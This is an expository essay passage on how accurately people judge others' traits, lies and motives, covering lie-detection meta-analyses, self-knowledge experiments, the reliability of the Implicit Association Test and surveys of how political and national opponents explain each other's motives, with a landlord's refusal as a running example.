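In 1995 the psychologist David Funder proposed the *Realistic Accuracy Model* to explain when judgements of personality succeed. *Accurate Personality Judgment* summarises the model as four steps: the person must do something relevant to the trait, the behaviour must be available to the observer, and the observer must detect it and then use it correctly. A failure at any step spoils the judgement, so if each step went well 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would go well only 24 per cent of the time.

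Suppose our landlord does dislike foreigners. His refusal is relevant only if he would have accepted a local with the same income. His most revealing behaviour may be a remark to his sister that the applicant never hears. He may advertise the flat again the next day without the applicant noticing. An applicant who does notice may take the advertisement as proof of hostility when the nephew has just changed his mind.

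Sociable behaviour passes all four steps easily. Almost any conversation gives an outgoing person the chance to talk and joke, the other person will almost certainly notice, and talkativeness needs little interpretation. Worry and curiosity happen mostly inside people's heads, which makes emotional stability and openness harder to judge.

Ordinary conversation rarely reveals whether someone is honest, because there is usually nothing to gain by lying. When there is, a dishonest person tries to behave as an honest one would. Hidden intentions are even harder to detect, because someone planning to cheat a business partner has good reason to give no sign of it beforehand.

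Connelly and Ones estimated how accurate a very large group of strangers would be if their individual quirks cancelled out completely. The group's ratings would correlate with people's self-ratings at 0.43 for extraversion but only at 0.22 to 0.34 for the other four traits, even after correcting for variation in self-ratings from one occasion to the next. For family members, the equivalent correlations are 0.80 to 0.91. Strangers therefore fail mainly at the first two steps, because they have not seen enough of the person, and discussing their impressions with one another would not help.

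People who know someone well can still misinterpret their behaviour. A single relative's ratings agree less with the person's self-ratings on agreeableness than on any other trait. But the combined ratings of a large group of relatives would agree more on agreeableness than on any other trait. Connelly and Ones infer that relatives see much the same behaviour but interpret it differently. For example, two brothers may disagree about whether their sister's motive for teasing is affection or cruelty.

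An observer's personality also affects how they judge strangers. Among 1,130 users of Rau and colleagues' smartphone app, more considerate people tended to judge strangers slightly more favourably, with a correlation of 0.14.

### Telling lies from truths

Experiments on lie detection can score judgments unusually reliably, because the experimenters generally know who is lying. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined 206 reports, covering 24,483 judges who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths and 47 per cent of the lies, so they were somewhat inclined to believe people.

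An advantage of four percentage points over guessing is almost useless for deciding whether a particular person is sincere, although *Accuracy of deception judgments* reports that it is slightly larger than the typical effect in social psychology. The judges called 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of truths lies, so a judgement that somebody is lying has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If one in ten of the explanations that landlords give were false, an applicant who thought a landlord looked shifty should raise the probability of a lie from 10 per cent to 12. An applicant who relied on demeanour as well as these judges did would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for one who believed every landlord.

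*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, used four meta-analyses to test whether people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few signs to find. Hartwig and Bond concluded that the main problem was how little liars' behaviour differs from truth-tellers', and that judges' mistaken beliefs mattered less. According to Levine (2018), people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact. In Hartwig and Bond's analysis, people also tended to judge someone a liar if they seemed incompetent, with a correlation of 0.59. An earlier review of 158 possible signs, by Bella DePaulo and her colleagues, had found that most were unrelated to lying and the rest only weakly related. In terms of Funder's model, lie-catchers mostly fail because there is little relevant behaviour to see.

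Some people look more honest than others, whether or not they are telling the truth. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a second analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which judges believed liars with a credible manner more often than truthful people without one. Bond and DePaulo also found that people seem more deceptive when they badly want to be believed. This puts people accused of a discreditable motive at a disadvantage, because they usually want very much to be believed.

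Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies with 16,537 participants and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no better than other people at detecting lies. Neither experience nor confidence was related to accuracy.

Lies in experiments may be harder or easier to detect than lies in everyday life. Liars in experiments usually have little to lose, so they may be calmer than someone who could lose a job or a marriage. But a lie about a motive needs less invention than many of the lies in experiments. If the landlord really has a nephew looking for a flat, everything he says about the nephew can be true, and he only has to leave out that the nephew was not his reason.

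### Whether longer observation brings accuracy or only confidence

Seeing more of a stranger makes judgements slightly more accurate, but only about some traits. In one experiment that Murphy and Hall describe, judges watched clips lasting from 5 seconds to 5 minutes. Those who saw longer clips were more accurate about extraversion and conscientiousness, but not about openness or emotional stability. In Melinda Blackman and David Funder's study, which compared about five minutes of video with about thirty, only the longest clips helped. Judges who watched for 15 to 20 minutes did little better than those who watched for 5 to 10. In another study, people who spent three hours with a stranger judged them no more accurately than people who spent 50 minutes.

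The kind of acquaintance seems to matter more than the amount. The work colleagues in Connelly and Ones's table had typically known the person for two and a half years but judged most traits only a little better than strangers did. Friends, who had known the person for just over three years, did much better. Roommates judged people's openness and conscientiousness far more accurately than neighbours in the same hall of residence did. Parents, who had known the person longest, did no better than friends. Connelly and Ones conclude that large gains in accuracy require intimacy. Friends and spouses hear about worries and plans that colleagues may not, and they see the person in situations where different people behave differently. A manager who has watched an employee at the same weekly meeting for years may have seen only a narrow range of his behaviour.

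People can become more confident in their judgments of a stranger with little gain in accuracy. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a man's case history in four instalments. After each one they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour, attitudes and interests, which were scored against the full case record. Between the first instalment and the last, their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent, but their accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 per cent. Guessing would have scored 20 per cent. The participants read about the man rather than watching him, but people who learn more details about a stranger may likewise overestimate how well they understand him.

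In *Consistency in personality trait judgments across online chatting and offline conversation*, people judged a partner during a text chat and again during a face-to-face conversation. Their two impressions were fairly consistent but, except for extraversion, mostly inaccurate. An observer whose second impression matches the first will probably think it confirms the first, even if both are wrong.

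People have some idea of which traits they can judge. *Meta-Accuracy of Personality Impressions* cites a study in which participants were most confident about extraversion, the only trait they judged with any accuracy. But knowing that extraversion is easier to judge than kindness does not help an observer decide which impressions of kindness to trust. When Daniel Ames and his colleagues asked people how sure they were of each impression, their confidence was a poor guide to which impressions were right.

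### What computers infer from people's writing

Several research teams have tested whether language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can infer personality from what people write. They normally compare the models' judgments with a questionnaire that the writers fill in about themselves. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models read people's Facebook posts and achieved correlations of 0.29 to 0.33, doing best on openness and extraversion. In another experiment, a model achieved about 0.25 to 0.40 on other written texts, but its stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews further tests, in which most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.5, though one team found mostly null or negative results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports a more realistic test, using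 transcripts of 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences. None of the three models achieved a correlation above 0.27. These figures are mostly better than a single stranger's, but the models may have had more evidence, since a collection of Facebook posts can cover years of someone's life. Newer models are more capable and may do better, but only where the text contains evidence of the trait.

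### The few tests that come close to motives

Almost all of this research tests judgements of traits, abilities or truthfulness. Even the lie-detection experiments do not test whether people can tell why someone lied, and usually the person lied because the experimenter told them to.

A few studies come closer to testing judgments of motive. Murphy and Hall describe one in which observers watched ten-second clips of speed dates and judged whether the daters were interested in each other. Observers in the United States, Germany and China were about equally good at this. Romantic interest is a motive, and the daters could say whether they felt it. But the observers had an easier task than an applicant trying to judge a landlord's motives, because they had to consider only one motive, in a setting meant to bring it out.

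Other studies test whether strangers can detect bias. Ambady and Rosenthal report that judges who saw very brief clips of teachers could tell biased teachers from unbiased ones. Murphy and Hall cite a study by Jennifer Richeson and Nicole Shelton in which observers detected racial bias from thin slices of behaviour. These results give some support to people who say they can sense prejudice in someone's manner, but how much depends on how well the researchers measured the bias, which is difficult to do.

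An observer can also read a person's feelings correctly and still be wrong about what the person is trying to do. During the 1984 presidential election, researchers showed judges 2.5-second clips of American newscasters' faces. One newscaster looked more pleased when he was talking about one of the candidates, and his regular viewers were more likely to vote for that candidate. He may have been trying to influence the election, but he may also have thought he was hiding his preference, or the candidate may have had a better week. Similarly, an applicant might correctly hear dislike in the landlord's voice, but the landlord might still have refused because of his nephew.

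## What people report about their own motives, and tests that bypass their reports

The applicant could ask the landlord why he refused. His answer may be false because he is lying or because he is mistaken about his own motive. In most experiments on self-knowledge, researchers ask people about things they have little reason to lie about, such as why they preferred one pair of stockings to another, so the wrong answers are probably honest mistakes.

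### What people miss about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a survey in which 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked whether it had mattered, almost everybody said no.

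In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. He looked and sounded the same in both, yet most students who saw the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as attractive, and most who saw the cold version rated them as irritating. The students denied that their opinion of the man had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

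A landlord could make the same mistake. If he dislikes an applicant for being foreign, he may come to find the applicant's manner irritating, and then sincerely say that he refused because of the manner.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly cause someone to act that way, without looking inward. Bibb Latané and John Darley repeatedly asked the participants in their experiments on emergencies whether the presence of other people had affected them. Participants always said no, although people were less likely to help when others were there. People who only heard the experiments described also expected the presence of others to make no difference, so the participants' explanations were no better than an outsider's guess.

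These experiments have a better criterion than most studies of motives. The researchers decided which participants were exposed to an influence, so they could measure its effect, though only on the group as a whole. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Seeing such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Hardly any students mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers, and some said that their mothers used Tide. But if the pairs only doubled the frequency, about half the students who gave an expected answer after seeing them would have given it anyway, so a student who credited his mother may have been right.

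Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results are weak evidence of how often people are wrong in general. The people who compared stockings knew their motive in the sense used here, since they wanted to pick the best pair, but they missed something that affected which pair seemed best. The bystanders' reports bear more directly on motives. If they sat still for fear of embarrassing themselves, as John Sabini and Maury Silver argued, then those who denied any influence had either overlooked a motive or were unwilling to admit it. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may be reluctant to say that something so trivial stopped them from helping a person in distress.

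### Explaining a choice one did not make

Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes how researchers at Lund University in Sweden checked people's explanations against a choice the researchers had watched them make. A researcher shows the participant two photographs of women whom other people had rated as equally attractive, and the participant picks the one they find more attractive. The researcher then hands over the chosen photograph and asks why they chose it. On some trials, the researcher uses a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

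In the original experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*) found that participants often didn't notice when the face they had chosen was swapped for one they had rejected, and went on to explain why they had chosen it. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, these explanations did not differ in emotional engagement, detail or confidence from the ones people gave for their real choices. Interviews afterwards suggested that participants had not merely been too polite to point out the mistake.

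The effect occurs with tastes and smells as well as faces. Hall and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a supermarket, where shoppers tried two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled it again while explaining their choice. The researchers had secretly switched the containers' contents. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

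If invented reasons are as detailed and confident as reasons for real choices, then detail and confidence have a likelihood ratio of about one and give an observer almost no reason to believe an explanation. But the researchers had misled participants about which option they had chosen, so the experiments do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons for choices they remember correctly. The choices also mattered very little, whereas a landlord who has turned somebody down knows whom he turned down and may have thought about it for a day.

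Researchers have little alternative to asking people about their choices. In a summary published by Lund University (2011), the Lund team calls self-reports an indispensable foundation for research in the humanities and social sciences.

### When people's reports are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the cause of an act accurately when the real cause is noticeable and is the kind of thing that people think would cause it. They also accepted that a person knows more than an observer about their own feelings, opinions and plans, and many motives are of these kinds. A landlord who thinks "not another foreigner" as he types his refusal has noticed his motive, and could report it if he were willing.

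Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. When they reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett, they found clear evidence that its participants knew something about what had influenced them. Psychologists who ask people to think aloud while solving problems have defended these reports, arguing that people are only putting into words what is already on their minds. Asking people afterwards why they did something, however, invites them to theorise.

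Delay adds another problem, because people can forget what they used to think. In 1970 Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen to do so moved towards the position in the essay. When asked what their opinion had been a week earlier, they gave their new opinion instead of the one they had reported at the time. Students in a control group remembered their old opinions accurately. A landlord who has spent six months telling people about his nephew could come to remember the nephew as his reason.

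### What friends know that the person does not

In Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, participants and people who knew them rated the participants' daily behaviour, and the researchers compared both sets of ratings with how the participants actually behaved. Simine Vazire concludes from this study and others that people know themselves only about as well as others know them, although most people assume that they are the best experts on themselves.

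Accuracy differs from trait to trait. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposes that two things decide who judges a trait better. If a trait is hard to observe, such as a tendency to worry, the person has more information than anybody else. If it is very good or bad to have, the person has a stake in the answer, and close acquaintances tend to be more accurate. In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people's opinions of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relation to reality. Some rated themselves too high and others too low, so vanity alone doesn't explain the errors. Their friends and relatives were often more flattering, but still gave the cleverer and better-looking people higher ratings.

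Friends can sometimes also see a person's resentments more clearly than the person can. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* describes a 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues in which acquaintances' judgements predicted people's laboratory behaviour better than the people's own judgements did in nearly every comparison. The traits included assertiveness, talkativeness and feeling cheated and victimised by life.

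Antipathy is hard to observe and very bad to have, so Vazire's model doesn't clearly predict who would judge it best. The landlord knows what went through his mind, but he would rather not think of himself as a bigot. His sister has less reason to deceive herself, and may have heard him talk about foreigners for years. The applicant has neither advantage, and the studies of acquaintances do not apply to a stranger who met the landlord for ten minutes.

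### Being mistaken and hiding the truth

Someone who hides a motive knows what it is, so their answers should change with the audience and with what they stand to lose. Kant worried about people who are mistaken about their own motives. They give the same wrong answer to everybody, including themselves, so anonymity does not correct the error.

Fazio, Jackson and colleagues (1995), in *Variability in Automatic Activation as an Unobtrusive Measure of Racial Attitudes*, found evidence that people hide prejudice. Students gave less prejudiced answers to a well-known questionnaire about racism when the experimenter was Black than when the experimenter was White. To get round this, Fazio and colleagues proposed showing people a face and then measuring how quickly they classified a word as good or bad. Someone who classifies bad words faster after seeing Black faces presumably has a more negative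 reaction to them. White participants' scores predicted some of their other judgements and behaviour concerning race, but did not match their answers to the questionnaire.

Psychologists had another reason for wanting such tests. According to *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* (Morehouse and Banaji, 2024), surveys and experiments by the 1980s showed White Americans expressing much less hostility towards Black Americans, while large racial inequalities persisted in housing, jobs, health care and the courts. One explanation is that many people still had attitudes they would not or could not report. But inequality can also persist because of past discrimination or present rules, so it is not direct evidence of hidden attitudes.

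### How the Implicit Association Test works

The best-known of these tests is the *Implicit Association Test* (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues introduced in 1998. In the version that measures racial attitudes, a person sorts faces and words as quickly as possible with two keys. In one stage, one key is for Black faces and unpleasant words, and the other is for White faces and pleasant words. Another stage reverses these pairings. Someone who is faster in the first stage than in the second gets a score in favour of White people.

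The score, called D, is the difference in average speed divided by how much the person's speed varies. It runs from −2 to 2. Project Implicit, the website where millions of people have taken the test, used to describe a score of 0.15 as a slight bias, 0.35 as moderate and 0.65 as strong. It no longer gives people these labels, according to Cummins and Hussey (2026) in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*.

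People who take the test twice often get quite different scores. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between the two occasions at about 0.5. At that level, someone who scores above average the first time has a two in three chance of doing so again. Cummins and Hussey give the standard formula for how far this makes a single score uncertain:

standard error = SD × √(1 − r)

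SD is the standard deviation of scores among the people tested, and r is the retest correlation. The race test's SD is roughly 0.4, which gives a standard error of 0.28 and a 95 per cent interval that extends 0.55 on either side of the score. A person who scores 0.40 could have a true score from −0.15, a slight preference for Black people, to 0.95, a strong preference for White people. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack calculated an even wider interval by using the test's validity instead of its retest correlation.

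Averaging many attempts at the test would reduce some of this variation, but the average might still reflect something other than attitudes. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) used a statistical model to separate the processes behind people's responses on the race test. The processes concerned with getting the answers right were fairly stable from one occasion to the next, but those reflecting associations with race were not. *New study challenges the core assumption* (Dolan, 2026) reports an analysis of 109,000 test sessions on 39 topics, in which scores depended more on people's efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations. Someone anxious not to make an error that looks racist might slow down in the stage where slowness counts against them.

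The standard test also compares two groups, so a score in favour of White people could come from liking them and feeling neutral about Black people, rather than from antipathy towards Black people. Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023), in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, used data from more than 100,000 people to compare how well four indirect tests predicted 250 outcomes. A version of the IAT that measured associations with only the stigmatised group predicted them best. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025) point out that earlier studies found weak or no correlations between different indirect tests of racial bias. If these tests are meant to measure the same attitude, at least some of them measure it badly.

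### How well test scores predict conduct

Two analyses that combined earlier studies came to different conclusions. Greenwald and colleagues (2009) examined 122 studies that used IAT scores to predict anything from drug use to personal relations. They concluded that on socially sensitive topics, the test predicted behaviour better than people's own reports did. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination*, were more sceptical of the evidence on race and ethnicity.

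Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) compared the two analyses. The average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour towards Black and White people was 0.236 in the 2009 analysis, against 0.148 in the sceptics' analysis, which also covered other ethnic groups. They attributed most of the gap to the rules for including results. The 2009 analysis was mostly limited to results where theory predicted a positive correlation, while the sceptics included many more results.

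The disagreement matters less for judging individuals. Even at a correlation of 0.236, someone with an above-average score has only a 58 per cent chance of behaving with more bias than average, and at 0.148 the chance is 55 per cent. Greenwald and colleagues reply that a small effect can do a lot of harm if it influences decisions about many people, or about the same person again and again. That may be a good reason for an employer to look at its hiring procedures, but it gives the applicant almost no help in judging one landlord.

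### Asking people against testing them

In 2026 believers in indirect tests and sceptics about them published a study they had designed together, so that neither side could later object to the method. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, tested 2,114 White Americans online. Dolan (2026), in *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior*, describes the procedure. In the first session, participants made four kinds of decision:

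- how much of $3 to entrust to Black and White partners
- whether to accept the way a partner had proposed to divide some money
- how to rate CVs with names typical of Black or White Americans
- which job applicants to accept, after seeing their photographs and qualifications.

A few days later they took four indirect tests, including two versions of the IAT, and then answered survey questions about their racial attitudes.

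Both kinds of measure predicted the decisions, but self-reports predicted them much better. Self-reports explained about 45 per cent of the differences between people in how far they favoured one race, and the indirect tests explained about a further 2.5 per cent. These percentages are for the tendency shared by a person's decisions, after a statistical correction for measurement error. Axt and colleagues found that the behavioural measures had weak reliability, so any single decision would be much harder to predict.

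On average, participants' indirect scores favoured White people, but their decisions slightly favoured Black people. Dolan reports that only about 7 per cent of participants both had extreme pro-White scores on the indirect tests and discriminated against Black people in their decisions. An observer who predicted discrimination from a pro-White score would therefore usually have been wrong.

The standard race test predicted decisions poorly on its own. Its correlations with the four kinds of decision were 0.03, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.14, as quoted from the study in Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025). At a correlation of 0.14, someone who scores above average on the test has a 54 per cent chance of showing above-average bias in that decision.

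Critics doubt that indirect tests add even the extra 2.5 per cent. *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes* (Feraco, 2025) shows with simulated data that two imperfect measures of one attitude will each seem to add predictive power to the other, even if neither captures anything the other doesn't. Feraco also reanalysed the study's data, assuming that both kinds of measure reflect a general racial attitude. The separate contribution of the indirect tests was then small enough to be due to chance, while the part specific to self-reports still predicted behaviour strongly.

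Schimmack, who writes the blog Replication Index, makes a related objection. Two thermometers left in direct sunlight will agree and both be wrong, and two nearly identical versions of the IAT may likewise agree because they share a source of error. In the published model, the attitudes that indirect tests measure and the attitudes people report correlate at 0.41. In Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a different assumption about the tests raises the correlation to about 0.74. If that is nearer the truth, the tests mostly measure, with a lot of error, the attitudes people would report if asked. Both models fit the data well, so the data cannot show which assumption is right.

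The tests may be more useful with some people than with others. Axt and colleagues found some evidence that the indirect measures predicted better among participants with weaker self-control in thinking tasks, and among those with less desire to avoid prejudice.

The result for self-reports is encouraging, but the participants had little to lose by being honest with researchers they would never meet. They also made deliberate choices, and someone who says they favour one group can easily act on that preference. A landlord accused of discrimination has a strong reason to hide a prejudice, and he may be answering months after the decision. Axt and colleagues agree that researchers should next study organisations where people have to answer for their decisions.

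### What an answer or a score adds to one act

Suppose again that a guest at a dinner makes a disparaging remark about some group, and that 24 per cent of guests who make it have a lasting antipathy towards the group. Somebody then asks him whether he has this antipathy. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who have it would deny it in public, because they were either lying or mistaken, and that 99 per cent of people without it would also deny it. In an anonymous survey, the figures might be 40 and 98 per cent.

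For the IAT, we can use a rough estimate instead of invented figures. Schimmack puts the correlation between a score and the underlying bias at about 0.3. If both follow a bell curve, about 74 per cent of the most hostile twentieth of people would score above average, compared with 49 per cent of the rest. If each piece of evidence is independent of the remark, the probabilities are as follows.

| New evidence | People with the antipathy | Everyone else | Likelihood ratio | Probability of antipathy |
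|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it in public | 80% | 99% | 0.81 | 20% |
| Admits it in public | 20% | 1% | 20 | 86% |
| Denies it anonymously | 40% | 98% | 0.41 | 11% |
| Admits it anonymously | 60% | 2% | 30 | 90% |
| Scores above average on the IAT | 74% | 49% | 1.5 | 32% |
| Scores below average on the IAT | 26% | 51% | 0.5 | 14% |

A public denial hardly changes the probability that he feels antipathy, because nearly everybody would make one. It shouldn't count against him either, though people sometimes argue that a bigot would deny it. An admission is much stronger evidence, since few people falsely confess to something so discreditable. Some do, perhaps to be provocative or because a critic has persuaded them that their discomfort is prejudice. An above-average test score still leaves about a two-in-three chance that he has no antipathy.

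Even if the landlord admitted that he disliked foreigners, that wouldn't settle whether he refused the applicant for that reason. His explanation of the refusal is more relevant, especially if it includes a claim that others can check. If he says he promised the flat to his nephew in February, the nephew can confirm or contradict it. A landlord who refused the applicant to keep out foreigners would be less likely to have made that promise before the applicant got in touch.

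## Surveys of how opponents explain each other

The applicant and the landlord may never speak again, so nobody is likely to compare their accounts. But political parties and nations at war explain each other's motives for decades, and researchers can ask both sides the same questions and compare the motives people ascribe to their opponents with the motives those opponents claim.

### Love of one's own side and hatred of the other

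*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports a survey of 497 Israelis, interviewed by telephone, and 1,266 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, interviewed in person. Interviewers asked why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. For each side they suggested love of its own people or country, then hatred of the other side, and people rated each motive from 1 ("certainly no") to 4 ("certainly yes").

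| Explanation | Israelis' average answer | Palestinians' average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Israelis act from love of Israel | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Israelis act from hatred of Palestinians | 2.30 | 3.45 |
| Palestinians act from love of Palestine | 2.23 | 3.34 |
| Palestinians act from hatred of Israelis | 3.27 | 3.29 |

Each side thought it acted more from love than from hatred, and that the other side did the reverse. Waytz and colleagues call this the *motive attribution asymmetry*. The asymmetry was even clearer when people had to choose one explanation. According to the paper's supplement, 72 per cent of Israelis attributed their own side's actions to love, and 90 per cent attributed the Palestinians' actions to hatred. Among Palestinians, 58 per cent attributed their own side's actions to love, and 83 per cent attributed the Israelis' actions to hatred.

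The two sides misread each other differently, though. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27, close to the Palestinians' own rating of 3.29. Their account of Palestinian motives differed from the Palestinians' own only in leaving out love. Palestinians saw far more hatred in Israelis than Israelis reported.

Waytz and colleagues also asked 285 Americans to rate a political party, from 1 to 7, on love of its own members and hatred of the other party. Half rated their own party, giving it 4.47 for love and 3.63 for hatred. The rest gave the opposing party 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hatred. But only 19 per cent of the sample leaned Republican, so these figures mostly compare Democrats' ratings of their own party with Democrats' ratings of the Republicans. Republicans rated their own party less favourably than Democrats rated theirs, at 4.10 for love and 4.04 for hatred across this survey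 and a later one. The ratings of the opposing party differ from Republicans' own answers by about half a point, compared with almost a whole point in the original comparison.

Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same pattern among 635 Republicans and Democrats in 2018 and another 641 in 2019. They found it again when 500 of the 2019 group answered the same questions three months later. People who felt that the other party threatened their side's resources or values ascribed worse motives to it, but did not describe their own party any differently. It is unclear whether feeling threatened makes people suspicious or the other way around.

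### Paying people to be accurate

In their last survey, Waytz and colleagues had 331 Americans rate the motives of their own party and then those of the opposing one. Before the second rating, they told about half of them that a $12 bonus would go to whoever came closest to the motives that members of the opposing party had reported. Participants who were not offered the bonus gave their opponents average ratings of 5.27 for hatred and 3.89 for love. Those who were offered it gave 4.35 for hatred and 4.70 for love, close to the ratings participants gave their own parties, which averaged 4.09 for hatred and 4.66 for love.

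People can evidently predict how their opponents describe themselves when they have a reason to try, but the participants may not have believed the description. Someone who thought the other party was full of hatred, and expected its members to deny it, would also have lowered their rating of that hatred to win the bonus. Some participants do seem to have reconsidered, because the bonus made people slightly more optimistic about a political agreement and slightly less inclined to think that their opponents could never change. It made no reliable difference to their willingness to negotiate.

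Asking people to imagine a member of the other side had less effect. In a survey of 498 Israelis, Waytz and colleagues asked some to imagine how a typical Palestinian thinks about the conflict, and others to imagine how that person cares for their family and grieves. Whatever the instructions, about 91 per cent said hatred was the stronger motive for supporting rocket attacks.

### What else people get wrong about opponents

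People can suspect their opponents' motives even without violence. In 2005 the psychologist Glenn Reeder and his colleagues studied how Americans for and against war explained each other's views. According to a press report quoted in Robin Hanson's *None Evil or All Evil?*, both sides attributed the views of people who agreed with them to ethics and principle, and the views of people who disagreed to narrow self-interest. *Hanlon's Razor* (Ballantyne and Ditto, 2021) adds that the people most involved in the issue ascribed the worst motives. Reeder's participants also suspected their opponents of hidden motives, and doubted that the opponents knew what these were. That doubt is reasonable, since people often miss influences on their own choices, but it applies equally to the participants themselves.

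Some of the suspicion may be unrelated to conflict. In Walmsley and O'Madagain's *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* (2020), 323 people read stories about fictional characters and expected the characters to behave worse than the readers themselves would want to.

People also misjudge what their opponents believe, which gives them more views to blame on bad motives. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government describes a study in Brazil, where supporters of the right-wing politician Jair Bolsonaro estimated that over 81 per cent of his rival Lula's supporters wanted abortion to be legal in the first three months of pregnancy. The true figure was 46 per cent, and Bolsonaro's supporters felt less hostile once they knew it. Guessing what one particular opponent thinks is hard too. Nautilus' *We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* (2024) reports a test in which 256 Americans did poorly at predicting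 other people's political beliefs.

Petrova (2026), in *Voters vastly underestimate the open-mindedness of their political rivals*, describes a study published in 2026 by André Mata of the University of Lisbon and his colleagues. The researchers first surveyed 198 people in Portugal and 402 in Sweden, who rated their own willingness to listen to contrary opinions. They concluded that people greatly underestimate how open-minded their political opponents are, and that people who learn this become more willing to talk across party lines.

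That comparison relies on people's ratings of their own open-mindedness, and most people would like to think that they listen. If they overrate themselves, the gap reflects both that and their pessimism about opponents, and nobody can tell from the ratings how much is due to each.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked people to argue the other side's case and had members of that side judge the result. The two sides understood each other's arguments well, and people who passed the test judged their opponents less harshly. Someone may be able to state an opponent's reasons convincingly and still be wrong about why the opponent holds them.

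### When two accounts of a motive disagree

If Israelis and Palestinians give different accounts of why Israelis support bombing, at least one account is wrong, but a survey cannot show which. Waytz and colleagues therefore use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers rather than an error.

A further limitation of their surveys is that the questions were about "many Palestinians" or "your party", so even members of a group were mostly describing other people. A Palestinian who said that love of Palestine explained the rockets may never have supported firing them. The surveys therefore compare insiders' and outsiders' opinions about a group. Insiders know more, but they also have more to protect, like the Israelis who told Halperin that they had never felt hatred.

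Motives are also hard to infer from behaviour in a conflict. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* points out that someone who joins in usually helps their own group and harms the other at the same time, so a wish to do either would explain it. Weisel and Böhm, in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (2015), used games that separate these motives. Each player could keep some money, pay it into a fund that helped only their own group, or pay it into one that also harmed the other group. In a second version nobody could do harm, but players could choose between helping both groups and helping only their own. The players were first football fans, matched with fans of the same club, an unrelated club or a bitter rival, and then supporters of political parties.

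According to Hughes and Stewart's summary, players tended not to harm the other group but were more willing to deny it help, and this pattern was most reliable between political parties. A party supporter could therefore truthfully say they would never hurt their opponents while still wanting them to do badly. A landlord who turns someone down is also withholding help, so the fact that he has never harmed a foreigner is little evidence of whether he dislikes foreigners.

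### Hanlon's razor and the enemy's own story

Several popular rules are meant to correct for this kind of suspicion. The best known is Hanlon's razor: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." Ballantyne and Ditto, a philosopher and a psychologist, take "malice" to include prejudice, spite and unwarranted self-interest. They take "stupidity" to include being misinformed, not paying attention, and even reasoning perfectly from misleading evidence. They imagine talking at a barbecue with a neighbour whose political views seem heartless. Following the razor means considering whether commentators she trusts have misled her before deciding that she lacks empathy.

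Ballantyne and Ditto doubt that Hanlon's razor, the rule against blaming malice for what stupidity can explain, makes people more accurate in general. It would if stupidity explained more disputes than malice does, but in many disputes one side is right. Some people act badly while thinking clearly, and others are both wicked and foolish, such as the aides of President Nixon who burgled a psychiatrist's office to find damaging information about a man who had leaked government secrets. Warning people about a bias rarely removes it, and Ballantyne and Ditto know of no research that has tested the razor directly.

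The razor also has a logical problem, because an explanation can be adequate to account for an act and still be unlikely. If an accountant makes 20 errors and all of them are in his own favour, carelessness could explain them, but the odds against careless errors all favouring him are about a million to one if each was equally likely to go either way. Using the razor also means assuming that the other person has made a mistake, but a landlord who is keeping his flat for his nephew, for example, has been neither malicious nor stupid.

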